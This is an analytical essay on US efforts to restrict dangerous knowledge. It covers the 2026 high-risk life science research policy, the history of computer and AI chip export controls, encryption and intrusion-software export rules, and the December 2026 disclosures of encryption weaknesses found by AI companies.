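US officials have tried defining research of concern by a short list of organisms, by a description of results, and by several combinations of the two. Cobb (2026), in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research*, describes the latest change as a move from a limited list of pathogens to the possible consequences of research. NIH's laboratory safety rules have centred on genetically modified material for nearly 50 years, and in August the agency proposed a similar expansion of them to cover all biohazards (NIH, 2026).

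Scientists can check a list of organisms before they start work, but they have to predict whether an experiment will make a microbe more transmissible, and the purpose of the experiment may be to find out. They can also strengthen a pathogen without meaning to. To limit the guesswork, the 2026 policy counts an outcome as a potential one if relevant experts would expect it with "a non-trivial likelihood", and excludes results that are technically possible but highly unlikely. Experts can still easily disagree about what is likely. Reviewers working from a grant proposal will have less information than the board had in 2012, when its members had a manuscript and could question the author, yet split over whether viruses that already existed were highly pathogenic.

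Defining research of concern by its results works better than a list for organisms that nobody has thought to list, but it can also include very different research. Tuberculosis was not among the 15 agents listed in 2012. It spreads slowly and doctors can treat it, so a strengthened strain is unlikely to cause a sudden pandemic. Yet tuberculosis projects made up about half of the 2025 suspensions, and 虎嗅网 reports that officials also stopped some antibody studies with no direct connection to a pathogen.

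In principle, the requirement of "significant negative societal consequences" should exclude such cases. The policy defines these as substantial harm to areas such as public health, farming, the economy or national security, and gives a surge in hospital admissions as an example. The definition also mentions information hazards. Much of the screening once done by the list of agents now depends on this condition, which two reasonable reviewers can apply differently. Marc Lipsitch, a Stanford epidemiologist who has long wanted stricter controls, told the journalists that the policy could be too lax or too strict in practice. *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, from the health department's preparedness office (ASPR), presents the same text as a single clear standard that replaces several "complex and subjective" ones.

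The penalties will probably push scientists towards the stricter reading. Scientists must state in writing whether a proposal could produce one of the seven results, and the independent board may audit up to a quarter of the proposals declared clear each year. If an experiment unexpectedly produces a banned result, the scientist must stop and report it within 24 hours. A laboratory that fails to recognise and report such a result can lose its current funding and its eligibility for more for up to five years. A scientist who is unsure therefore has good reason to declare the project or choose a different one. Officials may want this, but scientists could end up avoiding much more research than the government bans.

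The 2024 policy had been a compromise that used a much longer list for most research and a description of results for the most dangerous pathogens. It never clearly took effect, so there is no record of whether reviewers would have found it easier to apply.

### The scientific case for and against tighter rules

Accidents are the most serious concern for those who want tighter rules. A laboratory that makes a pathogen more transmissible creates a danger that may not exist in nature, and people far from the laboratory bear the risk. Accidental laboratory infections do happen, and some occurred with SARS after its epidemic ended. In 2014 Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby, a biosecurity specialist at Johns Hopkins, estimated that a year of such influenza research in one laboratory carried a 0.01% to 0.1% chance of starting a pandemic. If that pandemic killed ten million people, the expected toll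 would be 1,000 to 10,000 deaths per laboratory per year. Fouchier replied that the safeguards in his own laboratory made the true probability lower by many orders of magnitude. Lipsitch and Inglesby based their estimate on past infections across many laboratories, while Fouchier based his on the precautions at one modern facility.

The critics also question the benefits of gain-of-function research. According to the Congressional Research Service, they argue that it does not lead to vaccines or treatments, and that other methods, such as computer modelling, could be as effective. If so, even a very small chance of a pandemic would be hard to justify. The 2026 policy is consistent with this preference for alternatives, since it does not restrict purely computational research unless a country or entity of concern is involved. It also calls for a government group to monitor developments involving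 both biology and artificial intelligence.

Defenders of the research reply that viruses constantly mutate in nature, which is why influenza vaccines need yearly updates. If scientists know which changes would make a strain more dangerous, they can look for those changes in samples from birds and people and begin work on vaccines sooner. Before the 2011 experiments, nobody was certain that H5N1 could spread between mammals, and even the board members who wanted to withhold the details thought the world should know whether it could.

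That argument is stronger for the general finding than for the precise mutations. The value of knowing the mutations depends on whether viruses in nature evolve the same way as those in a laboratory, and on whether anyone is monitoring closely enough to notice. The board's majority and minority disagreed on these points in 2012. The defenders' case would be stronger if there were evidence that such research had helped health officials detect a dangerous strain earlier, and the critics' if natural strains had a record of becoming dangerous through quite different changes.

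Other critics accept that some experiments are too risky but say the 2026 ban goes well beyond them. The American Society for Microbiology argued that the ban's broad categories would impede the country's response to infectious disease, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*. Its chief strategy officer, Allen Segal, wanted the government to invest in safer facilities and training instead. Specialists quoted in Infection Control Today's *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (2026) made a similar argument about preparedness. Gigi Gronvall, an immunologist and biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins, believes the policy is meant to have a chilling effect on all infectious disease research. Officials deny wanting to impede ordinary research and point out that the policy permits work on essential medical products.

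Supporters of the ban also worry that it controls only federal money. A company or foundation that takes none can still pay for the same experiment, at least until Congress passes a law. The policy only encourages such institutions to adopt equivalent checks, though refusing may affect their future eligibility for federal funds. An institution that does take federal life-science money must report its privately funded projects in these categories every year. The risk of a pandemic is the same whoever funds the experiment. Private laboratories may also be less open to outside scrutiny, so a ban that moved the work there could leave officials knowing less about it.

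## Export limits on computers and chips

Unlike the policies on risky biology, export controls bind private companies even if they take no federal money. In the 1990s the United States used them to limit the speed of the computers that American companies could sell abroad without permission. A fast computer can produce knowledge that a government would otherwise have to get by experiment. McLoughlin and Fergusson (2006) explain in *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* that a country with data from past nuclear tests can use such a computer to simulate explosions, so it needs fewer new tests and can more easily hide its progress.

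### How the speed limit worked

Officials measured speed in millions of theoretical operations per second, or MTOPS. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, reviewed the limits repeatedly. GAO's *Export Controls* (1998) describes MTOPS as a guide to a machine's raw power, not to how fast it would run a particular program.

In January 1996 officials sorted countries into four tiers, using criteria such as a country's weapons programmes and the quality of its own export controls. Tier 1 was mainly Western Europe and Japan. Tier 2 covered much of Asia, Africa, Latin America and Eastern Europe. Tier 3 had 50 countries, including China, Russia, India, Pakistan and Israel. Tier 4 countries, such as Iran and North Korea, could buy almost no fast computers.

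An exporter needed a licence from the Commerce Department to sell a computer above the limit for the buyer's tier. The department consulted the defence, energy and state departments on these licences. Computers below the limit needed no licence, but the exporter had to screen the buyer and keep records. The number of licences fell from 395 in the 1995 fiscal year to 42 in 1997.

The 1996 rules set a higher limit for civilian buyers in tier 3 countries than for military ones, but exporters often could not tell whether a buyer was civilian or military. By GAO's count, 17 computers went illegally to a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory. An IBM subsidiary pleaded guilty and received the maximum fine of $8.5 million. The United States wanted the computers back, but after two years of negotiation Russia only moved them to a commercial computing centre in the same town.

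Congress responded to such concerns with a second, lower threshold. From February 1998, exporters had to notify the Commerce Department before selling any computer above 2,000 MTOPS to a tier 3 country, and officials had ten days to object. *Export Controls* (Westin 2001), a GAO director's testimony to the Senate, reports 3,764 completed notifications by September 2000. Officials asked for a licence application in 204 cases, and 165 of those did not lead to a licence. The lower threshold therefore stopped or delayed some sales. In January 2001 officials set the two thresholds at the same level, which ended this advance notice.

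### A thousandfold increase in ten years

The limits below are in MTOPS.

| Announced | Tier 1 | Tier 2 | Tier 3, civilian buyers | Tier 3 limit as a multiple of 1992 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1992 | 195 | 195 | 195 | 1 |
| 1994 | 1,500 | 1,500 | 1,500 | 8 |
| January 1996 | None | 10,000 | 7,000 | 36 |
| July 1999 | None | 20,000 | 12,300 | 63 |
| February 2000 | None | 33,000 | 20,000 | 103 |
| August 2000 | None | 45,000 | 28,000 | 144 |
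| January 2001 | None | None (merged with tier 1) | 85,000 | 436 |
| January 2002 | None | None | 190,000 | 974 |

The tiers did not exist before 1996, so the first two rows show one general limit. McLoughlin and Fergusson give the tier 2 limit of February 2000 as both 30,000 and 33,000; the table uses the figure that officials raised that August. The limit for military buyers in tier 3 was 2,000 in 1996 and 6,500 under the 1999 changes. In August 2000 officials dropped the separate military limit and applied 28,000 to all buyers in the tier.

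The tier 3 limit rose by a factor of 6.8 in the 16 months from 30 August 2000 to 2 January 2002, doubling about every six months. In the four and a half years before that, it had only quadrupled, doubling roughly every two and a quarter years.

The speed of single machines does not explain a doubling every six months, because ordinary computers did not improve nearly that fast. Westin put a new Pentium 4 personal computer at about 4,000 MTOPS in early 2001, and McLoughlin and Fergusson put most new desktops of 2004 at 6,000 to 12,000, so the fastest of those were about three times as fast as the Pentium 4. The 1996 limits were certainly out of date by 2001, when a home computer was twice as fast as the machines officials had tried to keep from military buyers in China five years earlier.

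Officials were also reacting to clusters, which are groups of ordinary computers linked to work on one problem. GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) reported that people had built clusters of up to about 70,000 MTOPS from parts anyone could buy, and that tier 3 countries, including India, had their own cluster builders. GAO concluded that controlling individual machines was ineffective. An advisory committee had told the Commerce Department about the 70,000 figure in May 1999, but the tier 3 limit did not exceed that level until January 2001, a correction lag of 20 months.

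### The auditors' criticism

GAO found that officials had mostly studied the market when they raised the limits, so the increases don't show that officials had repeatedly studied the danger and found it smaller than they thought.

The 1996 limits relied heavily on a Stanford University study commissioned by the commerce and defence departments. It concluded that computers of 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS were already "uncontrollable" and that computers of 7,000 MTOPS would be by 1997. GAO found no empirical evidence behind this forecast. One of the study's vague criteria was the number of machines sold, and it said that tracking them becomes difficult somewhere between 200 and several thousand machines. The study also did not assess what countries of concern could do with the computers, although that was part of its task. Its lead author said the government did not collect the necessary data.

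A 1997 law required the president to justify to Congress each increase in the limit. The justification had to cover whether other countries could supply such computers, all their potential military uses, and how those uses would affect national security. GAO judged the justifications of 2000, 2001 and 2002 inadequate.

The January 2001 limit of 85,000 MTOPS was based on the clusters that officials expected buyers to be able to build by the end of that year. Buyers could therefore get the faster machines almost a year before they could supposedly build their own. A 1998 study for the government had listed 194 militarily significant computer applications. All but four could run on machines below the new limit, which the president's justification did not mention.

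A year later officials predicted that servers with 32 of Intel's new Itanium processors would be widely available in early 2002. Such a server approached 190,000 MTOPS, so that became the limit. The justification named ten companies as producers. GAO contacted all ten for *Export Controls* (2002) and found that only one, Unisys, was making the machine by May 2002. Some of the others planned it for 2003 or later, and some had no plans for it because they saw no software or customers for it. A market research firm recorded no shipments in the first quarter of 2002.

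The forecast came from the computer industry, whose representatives told defence officials that the market would be "flooded". An industry coalition had also asked for the higher limit. The Commerce Department could have studied foreign supply itself, but senior officials told GAO that they lacked the resources. The commercial need was small. In 2001 the department received 16 licence applications for computers at or above 85,000 MTOPS and approved 15, including six for sales to China.

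Defence officials acknowledged that the limit of 190,000 MTOPS was based on the market and on what the administration believed it could control, not on what the computers could do for a foreign army. Machines at or below that limit met 98% of the Defense Department's own computing needs. A 2001 study from the National Nuclear Security Administration had concluded that even 10,000 MTOPS would significantly help China's weapon designers look for gaps in their nuclear programme.

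### Whether anyone could have controlled the machines

The Commerce Department conceded that the market for the Itanium servers "may not have materialized as quickly as anticipated" but maintained that the decision was right. Companies were mass-producing fast processors that buyers could link into clusters, and America's own nuclear laboratories were moving to clusters. Most members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a forum where 33 countries coordinated such controls, wanted to drop computer hardware from their list. The State Department agreed with GAO that the justification had gaps, but argued that weapon designers could do most of their work on uncontrolled computers if they were willing to wait slightly longer.

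GAO replied that clusters had real drawbacks. Without a manufacturer's software, operators had to schedule hundreds of jobs and move data by hand, and a Defense Department analysis of October 2001 found that clusters did not match the overall performance of the machines American companies sold. Raising the limit let foreign buyers avoid these drawbacks. Within the Defense Department, the science and technology office thought that countries of concern could already build clusters above 190,000 MTOPS, while the Defense Intelligence Agency thought those countries still faced significant obstacles.

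The government was wrong about when one product would arrive but probably right about the direction of the market. By 2004, sixteen of the fastest ordinary desktops had a combined theoretical speed above the limit. GAO was also right that being hard to control does not make a machine harmless, and Congress had asked for evidence on both questions. Officials' view of the danger is hard to infer from a limit that follows the market, so the thousandfold increase is poor evidence that the limits of the early 1990s had exaggerated that danger.

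In January 2001, President Clinton had proposed to go further by ending hardware controls for all but seven countries and protecting sensitive military software instead. GAO objected that nobody had yet developed the software controls. The 1997 law still required a limit expressed in MTOPS, and in 2003 the House of Representatives voted 217 to 207 against repealing that requirement.

### A new unit in 2006

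Specialists had lost confidence in MTOPS long before officials replaced it. In 1995, the Stanford study called it a poor basis for export control. Government and industry experts told GAO in 2000 that it did not account for new processor designs or clustering. Officials kept using it partly because the law named it and partly because they had not agreed on a substitute. The State Department said in 2002 that agencies and industry had been looking for one for more than 15 years.

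In December 2005 the Wassenaar members adopted a new measure, adjusted peak performance. It gives, in weighted teraflops, the peak rate at which a computer adds and multiplies numbers at least 64 bits long. A teraflop is a trillion such calculations a second. Scientific simulation needs the precision of long numbers, so the measure was better suited than a general count of operations to assessing computers for work such as weapon design. In 2002 the State Department had rejected a similar measure, adjusted gigaflops, saying it had the same problems as MTOPS and favoured some manufacturers' designs over others.

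The United States adopted the new formula and a new limit in February 2006. Correcting the unit had taken just over ten years, counted from the Stanford study. GAO's *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006) found that the justification for the new limit again fell short of all three legal requirements. In 2002, GAO had asked Congress to consider making the executive branch meet those requirements before it changed the limit again. GAO later recorded that suggestion as "not implemented".

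### From computers to AI chips

After a decade of raising the limits, officials began imposing new ones on the chips that companies use to train and run AI systems. On 7 October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that writes export rules, restricted sales to China of advanced chips, computers containing them and some of the equipment for making them. A year later the bureau revised the rule in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), which also describes the original version. The revision kept the licence requirement for all of China and closed loopholes, according to *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*. The press already expected at least one update a year. The next came in December 2024 with the bureau's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced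 Computing* (2024).

This was a change of direction, but officials had never found that fast computers were safe. In 2002 they had said that the machines could not be controlled, because many companies made ordinary processors and anyone could link them together. Far fewer companies can design and manufacture the most advanced AI chips, and American rules also apply to some chips that foreign factories make with American technology. That probably made control look feasible again, although smuggling and rented computing have since tested the controls.

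The purpose of the limits had also changed, from slowing the design of weapons to slowing the development of advanced AI. Officials needed yet another unit, because AI systems mostly calculate with short numbers, which the 2006 measure leaves out. The chip rules use total processing performance (TPP), which combines the number of operations a chip performs each second with the length of the numbers it handles.

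### The AI Diffusion Rule

In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, the Bureau of Industry and Security published the broadest version of the controls. Its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, extended chip licensing to the whole world. Like the computer limits of 1996, it placed countries in tiers, with exceptions for destinations that raised few concerns.

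The rule also restricted exports of model weights, the numbers set during an AI system's training that someone would need to run a copy of it. The restriction covered only certain advanced models whose developers had kept the weights private. A licence requirement could still slow the spread of those weights, but not of published ones, which anyone can copy. Because the rule controlled information as well as hardware, it was closer to the nuclear and biological restrictions than any limit on computer speed had been.

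Exporters did not have to comply with most of the changes until 15 May 2025, according to *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*. That month, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Morrison Foerster, mentions protests from industry and American allies but no new assessment of the danger by the administration. The administration also withdrew the 2024 biology policy in May 2025.

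The bureau promised a replacement but left the AI Diffusion Rule in the regulations for another 18 months. Exporters could not be sure which parts still applied, since some restated older guidance. The control on model weights was formally still in the regulations in June 2026, when the government issued an 18-day export order on two of Anthropic's models. In November 2026 the bureau repealed that control and most of the rest of the rule. It kept the worldwide reach of the rule on foreign-made chips and an exception for chip manufacturing.

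### Nvidia's sales to China

These disputes mainly concerned chips made by the American company Nvidia. Until January 2026, officials reviewed applications to sell Nvidia's H200 to China under a presumption of denial, meaning they would normally refuse. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced this with case-by-case review for exports from the United States of chips with a total processing performance below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The bureau expected the change to add about 100 licence applications a year.

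The conditions were strict. An exporter had to show that sales to China would not delay American orders, and total shipments of a chip to China and Macau could not exceed half of what American customers had received. An independent American laboratory had to test samples from each shipment. The buyer had to prevent unauthorised people from using the chips remotely, and the exporter had to list remote users from China and seven other places, including Russia and Iran.

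Because the limit is half of American shipments, the number of chips China may buy rises with American purchases. The bureau presented the change as a way to preserve American leadership in AI, and the rule contains no finding that the H200 had become less useful for dangerous work. The rule resembles the policy on computers around 2000, when officials let the permitted speed rise with the market. The earlier policy differed mainly in that it did not restrict how many machines a country could buy.

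The January rule also treated the same customer differently depending on where it wanted the chips. A Chinese company could have its application considered on its merits if it wanted them in China, but the presumption of denial still applied if it wanted them in Malaysia.

### The rules in late 2026

A company can use a chip it does not own by renting time on it in a foreign data centre and sending its work over the internet. The bureau addressed this in a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026, four years after the first chip controls. Officials had known of the problem since at least January, when they required exporters to list remote users.

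An exporter now needs a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre, anywhere in the world, that it knows will provide more than 12 million TPP to companies based in Macau or in countries under a US arms embargo, including China. The limit equals the combined rating of about 570 chips at the top of the January range. It applies to the total for a company's linked data centres, so an operator cannot avoid it by spreading the work across several buildings. GAO criticised the old limits in 2000 for ignoring this kind of linking.

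The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the buyer is American-owned and qualifies for an exclusion. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reported that the commerce secretary saw a "higher-than-normal risk" of diversion from those five countries. Factories that make chips for designers without US approval must presume that an advanced chip is a restricted one intended for data centres, and they now have fewer ways to show otherwise. This presumption is a little like the default secrecy of nuclear information.

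| Date | Change | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | First controls on advanced chips for China | Tighter |
| October 2023 | Loopholes closed, more countries and products covered | Tighter |
| December 2024 | Controls on foreign-made products extended | Tighter |
| January 2025 | Worldwide licensing and a control on model weights | Tighter |
| May 2025 | Officials decline to enforce the January rule | Looser |
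| January 2026 | Case-by-case review of H200-class chips for China | Looser |
| November 2026 | Limits on remote use, five more countries, formal repeal of most of the 2025 rule | Mostly tighter |

When officials were changing the MTOPS limits most quickly, they did so about as often as they have changed the chip rules, but every change raised the limits. Officials have both tightened and loosened the chip rules within a single year, so a company building a data centre cannot assume that today's restriction will be looser when the building opens.

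The resignation of Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, may have hastened the latest change, which the bureau announced days later. CBS News' *After Nvidia scandal, Commerce Department moves to curb remote access* (2026) reported that the resignation had heightened concern about China renting Nvidia's chips in Southeast Asia. But Morrison Foerster describes some of the revisions as generally anticipated, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) gives the growth of cloud computing as the reason for the change.

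The bureau issued the rule without first asking for comments, which it is accepting until 19 January 2027. Morrison Foerster expects the 12 million threshold and the method for adding up linked sites to be among the main points of dispute. Data centres that already provided computing above the threshold to the companies concerned need a licence by mid-February to continue.

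## Encryption and hacking software

US officials have also used secrecy and export controls against encryption, which scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. A strong encryption method lets criminals and foreign governments hide their messages. Someone who knows a method's weaknesses can read messages that others thought were private. Officials tried to restrict strong encryption for the last quarter of the twentieth century and then largely gave up. They have been much more consistent about keeping weaknesses secret.

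### What the agencies already knew

Until the 1970s, governments did nearly all serious research on encryption. The leading American agency was the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's own. Britain's equivalent is GCHQ.

Two people who wanted to write to each other securely first had to agree on a secret key. In January 1970, James Ellis of GCHQ explained in an internal paper that this was unnecessary in principle. His colleagues Clifford Cocks and Malcolm Williamson found practical methods in 1973 and 1974. The idea is now called public-key encryption because a recipient can publish one key for scrambling messages and keep a second, private key for reading them.

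GCHQ did not publicly acknowledge its work until December 1997. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford University published the same idea in November 1976, and in 1977 Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) found a method, now called RSA, that is essentially the same as Cocks's.

A method of attacking ciphers, now called differential cryptanalysis, stayed secret for longer. IBM staff discovered it in 1974 while designing what became the Data Encryption Standard, the US government's cipher for unclassified data. The NSA already knew of the method, and IBM agreed to keep it secret. IBM strengthened the cipher against it but could not explain its design choices, so outsiders suspected that the NSA had planted a weakness. Eli Biham and Shamir, by then both in Israel, made the method public in 1990. Don Coppersmith, one of IBM's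 designers, confirmed this account in 1994.

| Discovery | Known in secret | Published by outsiders | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| The idea of public-key encryption | GCHQ, January 1970 | November 1976 | Nearly 7 years |
| The method now called RSA | GCHQ, November 1973 | 1977 | About 3½ years |
| A way to agree on a key in public | GCHQ, 1974 | November 1976 | Under 3 years |
| Differential cryptanalysis | IBM, 1974 (the NSA earlier) | 1990 | At least 16 years |

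These cases are too few for a meaningful average, and the table cannot include secrets that no outsider has yet found. The gaps are still strikingly short, given that very few people outside government were working on encryption at the time.

During the long gap, users of the Data Encryption Standard had protection against an attack they had never heard of, but people designing other ciphers did not know to guard against it. Biham and Shamir found that several of those ciphers were much weaker.

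### Secrecy orders and voluntary review

In July 1977 an NSA employee, Joseph Meyer, warned the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers by letter that scientists who presented encryption research at its conferences might be breaking arms export law. Meyer wrote as a private citizen, and a Senate committee later accepted that the NSA had not prompted him. Universities still took the threat seriously. MIT delayed mailing requested copies of the RSA paper. At a conference that October, Hellman presented his students' work himself because Stanford's lawyer thought the university could defend a professor more easily than a student.

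In May 1978, Justice Department lawyers advised the White House that using export rules to block publications on encryption would be an unconstitutional prior restraint. Less than a year later, the government sought a prior restraint against *The Progressive*, but under the Atomic Energy Act rather than the export rules.

Officials could also restrict encryption through patent law. Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the patent office orders an application kept secret if a defence agency concludes that publication would harm national security. An inventor who then discloses the invention can go to prison. In April 1978 the office issued such orders for two encryption devices. George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, had helped to design one. Carl Nicolai and three partners in Seattle had developed the other, a voice scrambler for telephones and citizens'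 band radios.

Both inventors protested publicly. Officials lifted Davida's order within about two months and Nicolai's before the end of the year. The NSA's director, Bobby Inman, later conceded that the Davida order had been a mistake. Officials acted quickly compared with the other cases, but they did so after newspaper coverage and complaints from a university chancellor, which would not have helped an inventor who obeyed the order and stayed silent.

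A similar mistake happened in 1987, when the patent office ordered secrecy, at the US Army's request, for an identification method that Shamir and two colleagues had developed in Israel. They had already lectured on it in several countries, so the order could not have kept the method secret, and officials soon withdrew the order.

Inman wanted an arrangement that researchers would accept. In 1981 a study group of academics and officials, convened by the American Council on Education, recommended that authors send papers on cryptography to the NSA before publication. The agency could ask for changes, but authors could refuse. Davida, a member of the group, wrote the only dissent. He argued that outside research made encryption safer and that even voluntary restraint would damage that research.

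The scheme let officials object without going to court, but it worked only if everyone who had a copy of a paper agreed to withhold it. In 1989 Xerox submitted a paper on new ciphers by one of its researchers, Ralph Merkle. The NSA asked the company not to publish it, and Xerox agreed. Someone gave a copy to John Gilmore, a programmer and campaigner, who posted it on the internet. Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas later modelled this kind of situation, in which any one person who has the information can release it.

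### Encryption as a munition

Officials controlled products more firmly than papers. Until late 1996 the government listed most encryption as a munition, so a company needed a State Department licence to sell it abroad. In 1992 officials agreed to approve ordinary software quickly if its keys were no longer than 40 bits. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys, so there are 65,536 times as many 56-bit keys as 40-bit keys.

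| Date | What companies could export without a licence for each sale |
|---|---|
| 1992 | Mass-market software with keys of up to 40 bits |
| December 1996 | Up to 56 bits, if the company promised to develop key recovery |
| December 1998 | Up to 56 bits, without the promise |
| January 2000 | Any length, after a technical review, except to a few embargoed countries |

Key recovery let officials with legal authority obtain a copy of the key. Companies disliked it, partly because foreign customers did not want the US government to have such access.

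Outsiders soon showed that the permitted keys gave little protection. In August 1995 a French researcher, Damien Doligez, recovered a 40-bit key in eight days using spare computers. The following January, seven American specialists, including Diffie and Rivest, recommended keys of at least 75 bits for businesses and 90 bits for information that had to stay secret for twenty years. In July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, found a 56-bit key in less than three days with a machine that cost under $250,000.

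Officials took 16 months to correct the 40-bit limit, counted from Doligez's result to the rules of December 1996, and 18 months to correct the 56-bit limit. Both are close to the 20 months they took to respond to home-built computer clusters. The demonstrations showed that the limits left foreign customers exposed to criminals. But the limits were meant to protect American intelligence, and the demonstrations did not show that exporting stronger encryption would leave it unharmed.

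The rules also treated the same information differently depending on its form. In 1994 the State Department let an engineer, Phil Karn, export a textbook containing the printed source code of several ciphers, then refused permission for a floppy disk with the same code. PGP's developers later used this distinction to export their popular encryption program. They had its code printed as books and shipped to Europe, where volunteers scanned it back into computers.

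Officials defended treating software differently from books by arguing that software does something when a person runs it, while a book only informs. A November 1996 executive order relied on this argument when it moved commercial encryption from the munitions list to the Commerce Department's control list. The distinction is reasonable for people who cannot type or program, but the governments and organised criminals who most worried the NSA could easily have spent a few days typing in code from a book.

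Daniel Bernstein, then a graduate student at Berkeley, sued the government over the rules in 1995. He had written an encryption program called Snuffle and wanted to publish it with an explanatory paper, but the State Department told him he needed a licence. Judge Marilyn Hall Patel ruled in 1996 that source code is speech and that the licensing system was an unlawful prior restraint, and in 1997 she also ruled against the Commerce Department's version of the system. An appeals panel agreed by two votes to one in May 1999. The full appeals court then withdrew that decision to rehear the case, and the government changed its rules before the rehearing.

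As with *The Progressive*, the higher courts never settled the question. A different appeals court held in April 2000 that source code is protected speech, but it left open whether the government could still restrict it. In 2003, a judge dismissed Bernstein's challenge to the revised rules because Bernstein faced no concrete threat of prosecution.

By 2000 the restriction on exporting encryption was doing more harm and achieving less. Researchers at George Washington University had counted 805 encryption products from 35 foreign countries in 1999, and online shopping needed strong encryption at home and abroad. Officials decided that the restriction's benefits no longer justified the harm, much as they had with fast computers, and let people publish source code online if they notified the government. Their original fear had some basis, since police and intelligence agencies have complained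 about unreadable messages ever since.

The weakened products outlasted the policy. In 2015, researchers found that many websites still accepted the old export-grade encryption, fifteen years after companies had stopped needing it, and that this put visitors with modern browsers at risk. Unlike most restrictions on knowledge, one built into products does not end on the day officials lift it.

### Software for breaking into computers

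The next dispute was over hacking tools. After the Arab uprisings of 2011, journalists and researchers reported that European companies had sold surveillance software to repressive governments. In December 2013 the 41 members of the Wassenaar Arrangement added "intrusion software" to their common control list. They defined it as software designed to evade a computer's monitoring tools or defeat its protections, and then take data or make the computer run someone else's instructions.

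The drafters controlled the systems used to create, deliver or command intrusion software, and the technology for developing it. They exempted the software itself because people who discover a flaw often write such code to prove that it exists. Most of the problems came from the word "technology", which in export law includes technical information. A detailed report of a software flaw, sent to a manufacturer in another country, could therefore count as technology for developing intrusion software.

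In May 2015 the Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a US version. It included almost no exemptions, and the bureau would normally have refused licences for tools that used previously unknown flaws. The bureau received more than 260 comments, most of them hostile. Google warned that it might need thousands or even tens of thousands of licences to let its staff and outside researchers discuss flaws across borders. Waiting for a licence to report a flaw could have delayed its repair.

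These objections came from an industry with an interest in light regulation, but some evidence supported them. That autumn Hewlett-Packard withdrew from a hacking competition in Tokyo, where researchers win prizes for showing flaws to manufacturers, because it was unsure how Japan applied the control.

The bureau dropped its draft, and the United States asked the other Wassenaar members to reopen the text. In December 2017 the members exempted information shared to disclose a flaw or respond to an attack. The bureau issued an interim rule in October 2021 and a final rule in May 2022, which allows most exports of these tools for legitimate security work and keeps licence requirements mainly for certain governments and for buyers likely to misuse them.

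Correcting the international text took about two and a half years from the July 2015 comments, and the final US rule took almost seven. In the meantime, Americans did not have to follow the flawed draft, but the 2013 wording applied in countries that had adopted it. The entry has never left the Wassenaar list, so its retention rate is 100%, but that figure does not show how much the members narrowed it.

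In November 2021 the Commerce Department also tried a narrower approach, restricting American exports to four named companies, including NSO Group, the Israeli maker of the Pegasus spyware. With a list of companies, officials do not have to distinguish dangerous reports of software flaws from helpful ones. But the list works only after investigators have identified a culprit, and a company can reorganise under a new name.

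### The warnings of December 2026

By December 2026 the NSA was pressing organisations to adopt stronger encryption as quickly as they could. The immediate reason was that Anthropic and OpenAI had separately found weaknesses while testing unreleased models. According to VandeHei, the companies had been discussing this work privately with the government since the summer. The public learned of it on 2 December.

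*Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) describes two notices that US officials issued that day. In one, the NSA, the White House cyber office and the government's civilian cybersecurity agency announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some encryption now in use. They added that these "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". In the other, the NSA told operators of the most sensitive government networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand future quantum computers.

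The two notices were compatible, since a slow danger can still justify urgent preparation, but many readers found them contradictory. The NSA also published guidance on finding and removing several older methods, but did not claim that anyone had broken them. Eight technology companies endorsed the move the same night. Cryptocurrency prices fell sharply, and by Saturday an unnamed US official was assuring reporters that "the world is not ending" (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026, *The world is not ending*).

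Britain's National Cyber Security Centre learned of the discovery from the Americans through classified channels. Its chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, told journalists on 3 December that it was new and valid and concerned algorithms in current use. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*, reports that Whitehouse would not name the algorithms and did not expect criminals to be able to exploit the problem. The British agency kept its existing timetable, under which the most important systems should move by the end of 2030, although its American partner had asked for the work to speed up immediately. The two allied agencies publicly drew somewhat different conclusions from what appears to be the same discovery.

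The *New York Times* reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic weeks earlier to pause cryptography research, and that it wanted any further work confined to a small team that coordinated with it (Faisal, 2026, *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*). On 8 December the NSA disputed such reports and denied that it was slowing AI (Barrett, 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*). The exact terms of the request, and whether the companies regarded it as optional, are still unclear.

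In their joint statement of 5 December, the companies neither confirmed nor denied a pause. They said that the weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics and "have always existed". Anthropic and OpenAI have restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their most capable models. They are withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery, and are adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks on widely used encryption.

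The discovery dates are secret, so outsiders cannot calculate how long one company knew before the other. The statement places both discoveries "in recent months", which suggests a much shorter gap than the years that separated GCHQ from Stanford and MIT. Researchers at two companies using similar tools are more likely to find the same thing at the same time, so the gap may not indicate how long a group with weaker models would take. The apparently short gap still makes a long period of exclusive knowledge less likely.

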